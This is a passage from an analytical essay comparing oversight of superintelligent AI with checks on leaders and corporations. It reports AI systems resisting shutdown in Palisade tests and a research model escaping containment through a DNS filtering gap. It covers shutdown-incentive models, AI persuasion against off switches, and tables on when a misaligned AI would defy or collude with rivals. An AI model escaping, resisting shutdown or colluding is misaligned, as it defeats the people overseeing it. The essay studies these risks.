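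The essay also dates from the GPT-3 period, when reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding good results) had worked well mainly in games. Developers now use it to train agents that carry out long tasks, so powerful AI is less likely to be limited to the short-term work that people find easy to judge.

Even if Barak and Edelman are right about strategy, the human chief executive needs advisers she can trust. Barak and Edelman want an AI adviser to explain how each decision would improve something measurable, such as revenue or market share. But a chess program's only explanation for giving up its queen may be an enormous tree of possible moves, and a leader who took advice like that would be taking it blindly. The adviser also has to be honest and capable enough to notice when a superintelligence is misleading her, and an adviser that capable may be powerful enough to raise the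 same doubts as the system it is watching.

*Matthew Barnett's Shortform* proposes aligning increasingly capable AIs in small steps. Judging an action is usually easier than thinking of it, so people should be able to tell when an AI slightly cleverer than they are is behaving badly, and correct it in training. They can then use that AI to help align a slightly cleverer one, and so on. The plan works only if each step is reliable and small errors don't accumulate.

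### Experiments with weaker overseers

OpenAI researchers tried a single step of this kind in 2023, in work on "weak-to-strong generalisation". The method, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes it, trains a strong model on labels from a weaker one. The strong models generally did better than the weak ones, though not as well as when trained on correct answers. This was encouraging, because a model that merely copied the labels would have copied the mistakes in them. But the strong models had no incentive to mislead the weak ones, so the experiment showed little about overseeing a system that has one. *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises a 2024 study of weak models judging strong ones, in which oversight worked under some conditions but broke down when the gap in ability became too large.

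Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how fast it breaks down. They had language models play four games in which one side, the guard, tries to catch or stop the other. They rated both sides with the Elo system from chess, in which the chance that a guard rated G beats an opponent rated H is:

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

A guard rated 400 points below its opponent in a game wins about 9% of the time. Engels and colleagues used a public ranking of chatbots to measure models' general ability, then fitted lines showing how a model's rating in each game rises with that ability. From those lines they calculated how often a chain of overseers would succeed against a system whose general ability was 400 points above the first overseer's.

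| Game | The overseer's task | What happened as models became more able | Calculated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Judges improved, while debaters stayed about the same | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden killer in a group by talking and voting | Both sides improved, the overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw that somebody has hidden in a program | Both sides improved, the saboteurs faster | 10.0% |
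| Wargames | Keep a simulated AI from escaping from a company | Overseers improved, while the AI stayed about the same | 9.4% |

The success rates fell further when the chain had to oversee stronger systems. But greater ability helped the overseers more than their opponents in three of the four games. This supports Barnett's idea that judging is easier, but only for overseers whose ability grows along with that of the systems they watch. Human ability doesn't grow this way, so people would depend on the AI further up the chain.

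The chain succeeds only if every step does, so the chances multiply. If each of ten steps works 95% of the time, the whole chain works about 60% of the time, and if each works 99% of the time, the chain works about 90% of the time. Engels and colleagues note that American regulators want the chance of damage to a nuclear reactor's core to be below one in 10,000 a year. For a chain of ten steps to fail less than once in 10,000 attempts, each step would have to fail less than about once in 100,000. A chain with fewer steps has fewer chances to fail, but each overseer faces a wider gap in ability.

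These percentages come from games and shouldn't be read as the odds of controlling a real superintelligence. The researchers told the models to play villains, and describing an escape to a narrator is much easier than carrying one out. In the code game, cleverer saboteurs wrote working flaws more often but were no better at hiding them. The guards also lacked the access developers have to a model's inner workings. But people might get only one chance to stop a superintelligence, unlike a shop, which will soon catch a habitual thief even if it stops only one theft in ten.

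The debate result looks best, and newer work has tested debate with human judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 judges and chose ten scientific and technological topics that few people know much about, such as mirror life. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite answers, with three turns each and at most 100 words a turn. Each judge read one debate and picked an answer before and after it. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

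Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When one AI adviser argued for an assigned answer and took questions, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, so the adviser did not help. Groups using weighted voting did best, improving from 45.8% to 65.3%. People who felt very sure after a debate were also right more often, so an overseer could act on confident verdicts and investigate the rest.

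There were only two answers to choose from, so guessing would have been right half the time. Debate raised people's accuracy from below chance to only slightly above it, even though one debater always argued for the truth and was exactly as able as its opponent. The researchers also asked some judges about a related question, to see whether they had learned something general. Accuracy on that question rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. Carro and colleagues count this as a benefit that carried over, but the rise was far from statistically significant.

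AI judges gave mixed results across more than 75,000 decisions. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the drop might be due to chance. In panels of similar AI judges, those in the minority abandoned a right answer more often than a wrong one. In diverse panels the pattern reversed. These results weaken the case for Barnett's chain, in which AI does the judging at every step after the first, especially if the judges at each step are copies of one model.

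*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is more hopeful about AI judges. It favours using debate to produce training rewards when the judge is the weaker model. It also notes that AI critics have helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critics sometimes invent problems.

The best oversight method may change as the gap in ability grows. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI advisers work through their disagreement step by step until they reach a shared answer, which a judge then assesses. Compared with debate, this raised the weakest judges' results by 6.3% on average but lowered those of stronger judges by 3.7% and 2.8%. Strong judges can learn from a dispute between experts, but weak judges do better with a joint explanation. If people are the weak judges, they would have to rely on the advisers not to agree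 on something false. Researchers can't test either method across the gap between people and a superintelligence, because no superintelligence exists.

### Claimed proofs that control is impossible

Some researchers think no experiment could make oversight work, because they believe they can prove that controlling a superintelligence is impossible. But a proof can't show that a superintelligence would be harder to control than powerful people if it applies equally to a president, or to the software in a washing machine. The order "Disobey!", for example, is impossible to obey because obeying it means disobeying it, and this is just as true when a sergeant gives it to a soldier.

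Alfonseca and colleagues, in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, start from a famous result in computing. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly decide, for every program T and every input I, whether T will eventually stop or run for ever. Suppose somebody had a perfect harm checker that could examine any program and say whether it would ever harm people. Take any calculation T, harmless in itself, and write a new program with two steps:

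1. Run T on the input I.
2. If T stops, harm people.

Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program would harm people. For any program T, someone could write a new program that simulates T and harms people if and only if T stops. Checking the new program would then reveal whether T stops. Turing proved that no program can determine this for every T, so a perfect harm checker can't exist. This matters for superintelligence because such a system could run any program, and overseers who wanted certainty would need a checker that worked on all of them.

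The proof is sound, but it works equally well if the second step is "delete a file". No program can determine, for every other program, whether it will ever delete a file, yet people use computers quite safely because they don't need a verdict on every possible program. They can run only those they can prove safe and reject the rest, including some harmless ones. They can also stop a program after an hour without knowing whether it would have stopped by itself.

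The same proof applies to people. An officer could decide to work through a long calculation with pencil and paper and fire a missile if the calculation ever ends. No general method can predict, for every such calculation, whether the officer would fire, but people worry about generals for other reasons. Proving that a particular superintelligence is safe might still be hopeless in practice, because of its size and because nobody can define harm precisely, but that would be a much more specific problem than the one in the theorem.

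The law of requisite variety comes from W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. Suppose the world can produce D different disturbances, and a controller has R different responses. If, for any one response, different disturbances always lead to different outcomes, then:

number of different outcomes ≥ D / R

If an AI has 1,000 possible moves and its overseers have ten responses, at least 100 different outcomes remain possible, though the overseers may want only one. A superintelligence would presumably have far more moves than people have responses.

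But a good lock doesn't meet the condition in that formula, because it produces the same outcome against thousands of different burglary plans. A prime minister can issue many more decrees than a court has possible rulings, but the court can strike down any of them with the same ruling. A phone has more internal states than its owner has ways of responding to them, but the off button works in nearly all of them. The law therefore doesn't distinguish AI from politicians or phones. It does suggest that overseers need responses that each work against many moves. A cleverer opponent is more likely to find a move that nobody thought to cover, though the law can't be used to estimate how much more likely.

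Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, use requisite variety more modestly, as one of four things a person, group or society needs to be in control. The others are the ability to set and change goals, a working cycle of sensing, deciding and acting, and helpers whose goals fit its own. They count time and reach as part of variety. The slow chief executive has plenty of responses but too little time to use them, and AI advisers would give her more responses and more time only if their goals fitted hers. They conclude that, by this standard, people can lose some control to AI systems far below superintelligence.

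Rudnick tries to prove from definitions alone that humans cannot control a superintelligence. A superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than every human. Controlling it means limiting what it can do, and anyone who does that must be at least as intelligent as it is. A human who controlled one would therefore be at least as intelligent as something more intelligent than every human, which is a contradiction.

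The argument depends on the claim that only an equal or greater intelligence can limit a superintelligence. This is false as a general rule about minds. The rabies virus is a counterexample, and Rudnick himself gives a similar one, a parasitic fungus that takes over an ant's muscles. He answers that his claim covers only superintelligences, so ants can't refute it. But restricting the claim this way removes the reason for believing it, because it now applies only to the one case that nobody has observed.

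Prison guards can hold prisoners who are cleverer than they are, so greater intelligence doesn't always let a person escape control. The guards rely mostly on walls, which have no intelligence. Whether people could build a barrier that would hold a superintelligence is an engineering question, and it can't be settled from the definition of superintelligence.

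## Removing a leader and shutting down an AI

When other checks have failed, people can still try to remove a leader or switch off an AI. Voters can remove a leader, police can arrest him, and if neither works, his opponents can wait for him to die. Elections reliably remove leaders in strong democracies, but some dictators have survived every attempt to oust them.

Operators can stop an AI, reload the version that existed before a bad round of training, or retrain it, and nobody has these options with a leader. A party can't restore a prime minister to the person she was before ten years in power. A president who faces removal also has legal rights. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, argues that most legal systems could make an AI a legal person, but that none is required to and none should for now. A few of the writers he cites want courts to try robot criminals and punish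 them by reprogramming or destroying them, which operators can already do without a judge's approval.

But an AI, unlike a leader, can be copied. Napoleon's enemies exiled him to Elba in 1814, and when he escaped the next year and retook France, they still had only one man to capture. A trained model is a file, and if a thief, a careless developer or the model itself puts a copy on other computers, switching off the original leaves the copy running. People also can't count on outliving the model, because a file doesn't age.

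People may also come to depend on the AI. Suppose one system schedules a country's power stations and hospital deliveries. Switching it off might kill patients that day, while the danger from leaving it on is still uncertain. For presidents, constitutions solve this problem by naming a deputy who can take over within the hour. Operators could keep an older model ready and practise changing over to it, as hospitals test their backup generators. Switching off the AI gets harder once the staff who used to do the work have left and the older model can no longer do it well enough.

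### An AI that accepts correction

All of this is easier if the AI doesn't resist. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it, even though most goals would give it a reason not to. Their definition has four parts:

1. The AI tolerates its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off, and preferably helps.
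2. It doesn't try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures that break, such as a shutdown button, or at least reports the fault.
4. It preserves their ability to correct it as it changes itself or builds other AIs.

Few politicians would meet this standard. Many leave office when they lose an election, but hardly any volunteer evidence to a committee trying to impeach them.

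Soares and colleagues show that even a small part of corrigibility is hard to specify. They consider an agent with one shutdown button. The agent gets its normal reward if nobody presses the button, and a fixed reward for shutting down if somebody does. Suppose it expects a reward of 100 from its normal work and there is a 10% chance of a press. It could make a press impossible, which would reduce its reward by 2, or it could get someone to press the button.

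| Reward for shutting down | Leaving the button alone | Preventing a press | Provoking a press | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95 | 98 | 50 | Prevents the press |
| 100 | 100 | 98 | 100 | Has no reason to prevent a press or to provoke one |
| 200 | 110 | 98 | 200 | Provokes the press |

The agent in the top row is like a dictator who clings to power because he expects to go to prison if he loses it. The agent in the bottom row is like a chief executive whose severance pay is so generous that she wants the board to fire her. The second agent may be more dangerous, because if it can't reach its own shutdown button, it might do something harmful to frighten people into pressing it.

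The middle row is an example of utility indifference, in which designers set the shutdown reward to match what the agent would otherwise expect. Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes the aim as an AI that doesn't want to prevent or cause a button press, and that wants to keep the button working even if it can modify itself. The simple version in the table achieves only the first part. If the button breaks, the agent gets a reward of 100 whether or not anyone repairs it, so it won't give up even 1 to repair it. It also has no reason to build the button into other AIs.

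Designers could add penalties for behavior such as deceiving people or blocking the shutdown button. Soares and colleagues think this would lead a clever agent to search for ways to influence people that fall outside the programmers' definition of deception. They compare adding such penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. In 2015 they knew of no design that met all their requirements.

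Researchers have since tried other designs. *Shutdown seeking AI* (2024) proposes giving an AI the goal of being shut down, and argues that designers can overcome the danger in the table's bottom row. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents to have no preference between longer and shorter games, so that they would gain nothing by delaying a shutdown. The agents collected coins on a small grid, and some could lengthen the game by moving onto a button. They learned to choose between game lengths more or less at random, and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in whatever length of game they had.

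Thorstad (2026) objects in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that agents that don't care when they are shut down would keep choosing at random between a short game and a longer one, however many more coins the longer one offered. A company would similarly get less from an AI that didn't care whether it had time to finish a project. That loss may be acceptable for the few most powerful systems, but a competitor might not accept it.

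### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, start from an AI that wants what is good for a person but isn't sure what that is. A robot is considering an action, and U is the action's value to the person. The robot has three choices:

- **Act at once**, without giving the person a say. On average this yields E[U], the possible values of U weighted by their probabilities.
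- **Switch itself off**, which yields 0.
- **Defer**, by proposing the action and waiting. A person who judges perfectly will allow the action if U is above 0 and switch the robot off if it is below. The result is whichever is larger, U or 0, so the average is E[max(U, 0)].

Deferring to a person who always makes the right choice can never be worse than the robot's other options, because max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0. It is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. The robot accepts the off switch because it learns something about U when a person reaches for the switch, which it would not if lightning happened to hit it.

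Real people make mistakes, so suppose the person decides wrongly in a fraction e of cases, whether the action is good or bad. A good action is worth +10 and a bad one −20.

| | Unsure robot | Confident robot |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the action is good | 60% | 99% |
| Acting | 6 − 8 = −2 | 9.9 − 0.2 = 9.7 |
| Switching itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Deferring to a perfect person | 6 | 9.9 |
| Deferring to a person who errs | 6 − 14e | 9.9 − 10.1e |
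| Error rate at which deferring stops paying | About 43% | About 2% |

The unsure robot should ask almost anyone who does better than a coin toss. If the person does worse than that, it switches itself off. The confident robot gains only 0.2 from a perfect overseer, so an overseer who is wrong more than about 2% of the time is worse than having no overseer. If the chance of a bad action falls to one in a thousand, this error limit falls to about 0.2%.

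Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. Nobody would want the car to give the toddler an off switch. A system that knows far more than its overseers would see its relationship to them in the same way. It would more often be confident in its own judgment and would expect people to make more mistakes.

Human subordinates often defer because they accept that a decision is someone else's to make. A finance minister who is 99% sure that the prime minister has chosen the wrong tax rate may still carry out her decision for this reason. The robot in the game gives the person's authority no weight and defers only when her judgement is likely to improve the result. One possible remedy is to make the robot value obedience for its own sake. If the person errs 5% of the time, the confident robot expects 9.7 from acting and about 9.4 from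 deferring, so it would defer if it valued obedience at 0.5. If she errs half the time, deferring lowers the expected result by 4.85, so the robot would have to value obedience much more.

In the game, a confident robot that ignores a mistaken person helps that person. The danger is a robot that is confident but wrong about what people value. Soares and colleagues had already described one, an AI told to maximise people's inner satisfaction. It might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better, and study people to find out. But it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging them, because it is certain about its goal. So an AI's uncertainty protects people only if it covers the mistakes that designers actually make.

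The model is also highly simplified. It covers a single decision, and the person's choice is the robot's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. They also find that a robot is less useful when it is more uncertain than the evidence warrants, and that this loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

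*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error, and calls the original assumptions about both typically unrealistic. The 2% limit is therefore only an illustration, but the tendency behind it doesn't depend on the exact numbers. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) covers cases where the robot and the person see different things. Even someone who reasons perfectly will press the switch at the wrong time if only the robot can see the facts that matter.

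### Why a request might be enough

Thorstad thinks researchers haven't shown that shutdown would be hard when it matters. He grants that some AIs will resist some shutdowns, but he thinks an argument about catastrophe must show that an AI would keep going even after people urgently warned it that it was about to cause one.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved, under certain assumptions, that an agent that expects a better outcome from continuing than from stopping will reliably keep its shutdown button from being pressed. Thorstad thinks theorists have left out how a request can change an agent's preferences. His dog would rather eat something disgusting off the pavement than not, but when he tells it to drop the thing, its preference changes and it does. In Thorstad's view, a request to shut down changes what an agent expects from continuing, because the request is a strong sign that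 something has gone wrong. An agent that cares about people's wishes would also dislike defying the request.

Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar assumed that a model is equally likely to learn any set of aims that fits its behaviour in training. They argued that in a new situation with many ways to carry on and one way to stop, most such aims favour carrying on. Thorstad answers that models learn general ideas from their training. Someone who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because no albino snake came up in the lessons.

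These are good answers to the theorems, and they fit how current language models behave. But they assume that the AI cares about what people want, or at least believes their warnings, and such an AI is less likely to need an emergency shutdown. A shutdown request would still be valuable if a well-meaning AI had made a mistake, but it would do little to stop an AI that knew it was about to harm people and didn't mind.

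### Models that kept working

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous abilities in AI, began testing in 2025 whether models would let people shut them down. In the full study, which Thorstad describes, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 leading models a list of maths problems. The model had to use a command to request each problem. Partway through, it received a message warning that its next request would run a script to shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems.

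The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. Schlatter and colleagues then added instructions to comply:

| Instruction | GPT-5 | o3 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply with a shutdown | 0% | 2% | 72% |
| Comply even if it interrupts the task | – | – | 67% |
| Shutdown takes priority over every other instruction | – | – | 2% |

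The dashes mark rates that Thorstad's account omits.

Google DeepMind researchers suspected that the instructions had confused the models. The models were told to allow a shutdown, but to do so they had to keep requesting problems, which might look like disobedience. When the researchers explained this to three leading models, the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they told the models that the shutdown was part of a plan to wipe them and replace them with a more capable system. A model acting to preserve itself should have resisted more after hearing that.

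So the study is poor evidence that models want to survive. Thorstad adds that it covered one harmless task, and that after the first instruction a single model accounted for most of the problem. The study is better evidence for the more ordinary worry that a model will keep going if, for whatever reason, it treats finishing its task as more important than a stop order. In an emergency, operators may not have time to find the wording that works.

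Encouragingly, newer Claude models no longer blackmail the executive in Anthropic's experiment, though some may have recognised it as a test. The best-documented shutdown failure of 2026 happened because the off switch didn't work, not because the model resisted.

### OpenAI's two pauses

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company stopped running its frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, also announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold. The company also acted because of early evidence that its coming model, Astra, might have reached its "Critical" level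 of hacking ability.

OpenAI also uses detectors that inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each small piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. This monitoring uses computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The default is therefore to pause, whereas a president stays in office if parliament can't agree on whether to remove him.

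These measures failed within five weeks. On 20 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, a research model was working on a question in an environment meant to keep it offline. It found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns website names into numerical addresses, and used it to contact an outside chatbot. The monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand.

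OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, and decided not to resume training one of them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the replacement for the switch that failed. The new system is connected to every research job in which a model produces output, and it stops that output within 35 seconds of a decision to halt the job. Output also stops if the system itself breaks down. By November, when OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company was also running frontier training without live internet access and continually testing the containment with its strongest models.

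No country can remove a president in 35 seconds, so this is an advantage for people who control AI. But the 35 seconds start only after somebody decides to shut the AI down. The August rules allowed up to an hour to notice and judge a problem, and an AI working at 100 times human speed could do 100 hours of human work in that time. Even in 35 seconds, it could do nearly an hour of work. Control Room covers only OpenAI's own research computers, so it couldn't stop a copy that had left them.

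The pauses are evidence that a company can stop valuable AI work at great cost to itself, but not that all its competitors will do the same. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that, after the August pause, Anthropic said it had no need to slow down. Also, in both cases OpenAI was stopping models that made no known effort to stay switched on.

### Could an AI talk people out of it?

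Geoffrey Hinton doubts that any off switch will work in the long run. In September 2026 he discussed a bill in the US Congress that would require an emergency shutdown mechanism for AI and let the Department of Homeland Security decide when to use it. ZN.ua's *Аварійний вимикач не спрацює, треба, щоб ШІ «любив нас більше за себе»* reports that he told CNN a superintelligence could persuade people not to use the mechanism. He supported a separate proposal to make leading companies let independent experts check their models.

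People have talked their way out of removal before. When Napoleon returned from Elba, the soldiers sent to arrest him joined him instead. A superintelligence might be able to avoid shutdown without lying. If hospitals relied on it, it could tell officials how many patients would die during a shutdown, and they would have to weigh those deaths against a danger they couldn't measure.

After Waterloo, the British sent Napoleon to St Helena, a remote island in the South Atlantic, where he could not persuade an army to follow him. Operators could similarly prevent contact between the AI and the people who can shut it down, and bind those people to rules written in advance. They could also leave the decision to a simple device such as a timer, which the AI could not persuade. OpenAI's system already stops output if it breaks down, and a stricter one could stop the AI every day unless several people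 separately agreed to continue.

These measures would make persuasion harder, and they are a good answer to the claim that an off switch is useless. They work best on an AI that few people talk to, but companies build AI for people to talk to. An AI with millions of users could turn public opinion against the people who control the switch, or against the rules those people must follow. People also have to choose the timer's settings, and they may want the AI's advice. An automatic trigger has to recognise the emergency, which a superintelligence might disguise.

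Greater intelligence doesn't guarantee persuasion. Brilliant lawyers lose cases when the evidence is against them, and some voters will never change their minds. Nobody knows how much more persuasive than the best humans an AI could become, so Hinton's prediction is a reasonable fear with little direct evidence. He was also talking about the long run, and an off switch that works on the systems of the next few years could still give people time to study them before building anything more capable.

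In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, company leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Such limits would help keep the off switch useful, but they would have to bind every developer able to build a stronger system.

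## Corporations, states and rival AIs as checks on one another

Nobody can simply shut down Microsoft or China. Courts can dissolve companies but hardly ever dissolve large ones, and no court can dissolve a nuclear power. Organisations like these can outlive everyone who works for them. They can do things no individual could, such as design airliners and run power grids, and their aims often differ from what most people want. If agents like these lead to catastrophe, people who give the common reply can fairly ask why it hasn't happened already.

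### Grace's corporation argument

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, sets out the case for AI catastrophe in three steps, then replaces "AI system" with "corporation".

| Step | AI systems | Corporations |
|---|---|---|
| They pursue goals | Developers will build goal-seeking systems because they are useful | Owners want companies that pursue goals, for the same reason |
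| The goals are bad for people | Most goals conflict with ours, and nobody knows how to give a system the right one | Maximising revenue conflicts with human welfare, and nobody knows how to give a company a precise goal |
| They can take control | Systems far abler than people will seize the future quickly or acquire it gradually | Companies far abler than any one person will do the same |

Grace accepts that corporations cause real problems, but people don't generally expect those problems to end humanity. If the argument about AI leads to a false conclusion when applied to corporations, it is missing something. Grace suggests three things that might be missing: corporations consist of people, who can rein them in somewhat; they may not be clever enough; and they may not pursue their goals consistently enough. Anyone who thinks AI is more dangerous has to add one of these differences to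 the argument and defend it.

Grace ends the essay by calling existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, but sees no good reason to think it overwhelmingly likely.

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang used the comparison differently, in a BuzzFeed essay arguing that the real danger to civilisation is runaway capitalism. Chiang thought that billionaires imagine an AI that will stop at nothing because that is how they run their own companies. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied in 2018 in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*. He agreed that companies pursue money much as evolution pursues reproduction, and that both ignore much of what people value. But he argued that this resemblance isn't evidence about whether superintelligence is a real danger, just as calling the Pentagon's budget a black hole isn't evidence about whether black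 holes exist. Researchers such as Nick Bostrom had also raised the fear of superintelligence before billionaires took it up.

Some of Alexander's readers objected that Chiang was really attacking capitalism, and that a person can worry about both capitalism and AI. Either way, Alexander's reply works only against an argument about why people hold a belief, so it doesn't answer Grace's argument, which is about whether the belief follows from its premises.

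### Where organisations beat their best member

Bostrom distinguishes speed, quality and collective superintelligence, the last of which combines many minds. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* says that corporations come closest to collective superintelligence, although Bostrom uses that term only for groups far more powerful than any that exist.

Organisations do best at work they can divide. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* gives the example of Boeing, whose best airliner is far better than anything one of its engineers could design alone. But a company as big as Microsoft, trying to win at Go in 2010, could have done little more than pick its strongest player, and would probably have lost to the world champion. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game against a team of internet users who voted on each move.

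A simple calculation shows why extra people help so little with strategy. Suppose that each person suggests one plan, that the quality of plans follows a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, and that the group always picks the best. The chosen plan then scores, on average:

| People suggesting plans | Average quality of the best plan |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 10 | 115 |
| 100 | 125 |
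| 1,000 | 132 |
| 1,000,000 | 149 |

An AI whose ordinary plans scored 160 would beat the best of a million people. The calculation also overstates the group's ability, because colleagues tend to have similar ideas and somebody has to recognise the best one. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that a commentator took for a mistake. A committee of strong players would probably have rejected the move, but it helped to win the game.

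An organisation with 1,000 staff can do 1,000 hours of work in an hour, but it can't make a decision faster than the people who have to agree to it. Regulators can often keep up with companies because both are about equally slow. An AI could do a huge amount of work and also respond within seconds.

Corporations are superintelligent at some tasks, but Grace's suggestion that they aren't clever enough is right about other tasks. According to Arbital, big-picture strategy is more like Go than aircraft design, and companies are often worse at it than their cleverest employee. A company that wanted to seize power would need to be good at strategy above all.

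Grace counters that individual cleverness was never the main source of human power. A genius in the Stone Age might have struggled all day to get a pot of water, while an average person today can order drinks from across the ocean. The Manhattan Project took about 100,000 people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann helping. A machine somewhat cleverer than von Neumann would therefore not outdo a whole society, and people might refuse to give it money, legal rights or a position of trust.

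This argument is a good reply to anyone who expects one slightly superhuman AI to conquer the world in a week. It is weaker if millions of copies work together, and Grace herself guesses that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing society's knowledge and at coordinating. If organisation is the main source of power, AI becomes much more dangerous once it can organise itself.

### Employees who refuse, leak or leave

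A company can act only through people, who have interests of their own. An executive may turn down a profitable crime because she would risk prison while shareholders got most of the money. Arbital makes this point with the example of a company having a rival's chief executive murdered. These conflicting interests also explain why companies pursue their goals so inconsistently. Nearly everyone at a company also wants to go on living, so it would have trouble finding employees to carry out a plan to wipe out humanity.

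Large conspiracies also tend to leak. Suppose a criminal plan needs 100 employees, and each has a 1% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. With 1,000 employees, it is above 99.99%. A thousand copies of one AI might not decide independently. If they all reasoned alike, the chance that any of them reported the plan could stay near 1% no matter how many took part.

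Real employees are less likely to speak up than the calculation implies, because they need their salaries and each can hope that somebody else will do it. Tobacco companies employed thousands of people and still hid much of what they knew about smoking for decades. Jeffrey Wigand, a former research chief at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, did not speak out on American television until 1996.

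*Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity* counts a company's computers as part of the company. On this view, corporations will grow more intelligent as their AI does. The essay also reports the objection that organisations are less versatile than people, a limit that AI could remove. These changes could make corporations more like a superintelligence in ability, but a company that replaced most of its staff with AI would be a worse example of an agent that people have learned to live with, because it would lose most of the people who could refuse an order.

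### The harm they have done anyway

Corporations and states, which some people cite as reassurance about superintelligent AI, have enslaved and killed millions. The English East India Company had its own army and came to rule much of India. It kept collecting taxes during the Bengal famine of 1769–70, which killed millions of people. Smoking still kills millions every year, and most countries allow companies to sell cigarettes. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* uses historical cases like these to argue that fears about superintelligence extend patterns people have already seen.

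Most of the victims in these cases had no organisation on their side as strong as the one harming them. When one appeared, it often made a difference. The British government took over the East India Company's territories in 1858, after a rebellion. Individual smokers sued the largest American cigarette makers for decades with very little success, but in 1998 the companies agreed to pay 46 states more than $200 billion.

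Arbital describes corporations as existing among equals. They deal with companies of the same size, governments, and trading partners they can't do without, all made up of people who think at the same speed. Many of the checks on individual rulers also apply to corporations, because prosecutors can jail a director as well as fine the company. No court above states can reliably enforce its rulings on them, so restraining a state depends even more on other states.

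This supplies the missing premise that Grace asks for. People can live with corporations and states largely because other organisations can stop them, and many people have suffered where no organisation could. A single superintelligence far stronger than everything around it would have no equal to stop it, but several superintelligences might be able to stop one another.

### The case for a balance among AIs

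At least three companies have AI systems near the frontier at the end of 2026, so it is quite plausible that there will be several rival superintelligences. Developers have a reason to expose faults in one another's systems, and one developer's AI could help defend against an AI that had escaped another developer's control.

The figures for the ambitious aide also apply to an AI. Suppose it values seizing power at 100, would lose 50 if it failed, and gets 10 from continuing to serve. It would then defy only if it expected defiance to be worth more than 10.

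| The AI's situation | Chance of success | What success is worth to it | Value of defiance | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone against people | 90% | 100 | 85 | Defies |
| Alone against people and rival AIs | 30% | 100 | −5 | Obeys |
| Together with two rivals, splitting the gains | 95% | 33 | About 29 | Defies |
| Together with two AIs that want the same outcome | 95% | 100 | 92.5 | Defies |

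Rivals can therefore keep a badly aligned AI obedient without changing its aims, as long as they don't join it. Splitting the gains gets less attractive as more partners need a share, and with these figures an eight-way split would be worth slightly less than obedience. But AIs that want the same outcome don't have to split anything, because each gets everything it wants.

Robin Hanson expects law to maintain the balance of power. In Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears* (2023), he notes that large organisations, which he also calls "superintelligent", supply AI. They test their systems in detail because testing is cheap and they are liable for the damage their systems do. Hanson therefore thinks the most likely future "looks like lawful capitalism", with many suppliers and change that is rapid but mostly gradual.

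Hanson had already argued in *Prefer Law to Values* (Overcoming Bias, 2009) that people should care more about sharing laws with robots than sharing values. He compared the arrival of robots far more capable than people to choosing a country to retire in. Retired people have few skills to sell, so they most need neighbours who respect their property. If robots keep the peace among themselves with the same laws that protect people's savings, they have a reason not to weaken those laws.

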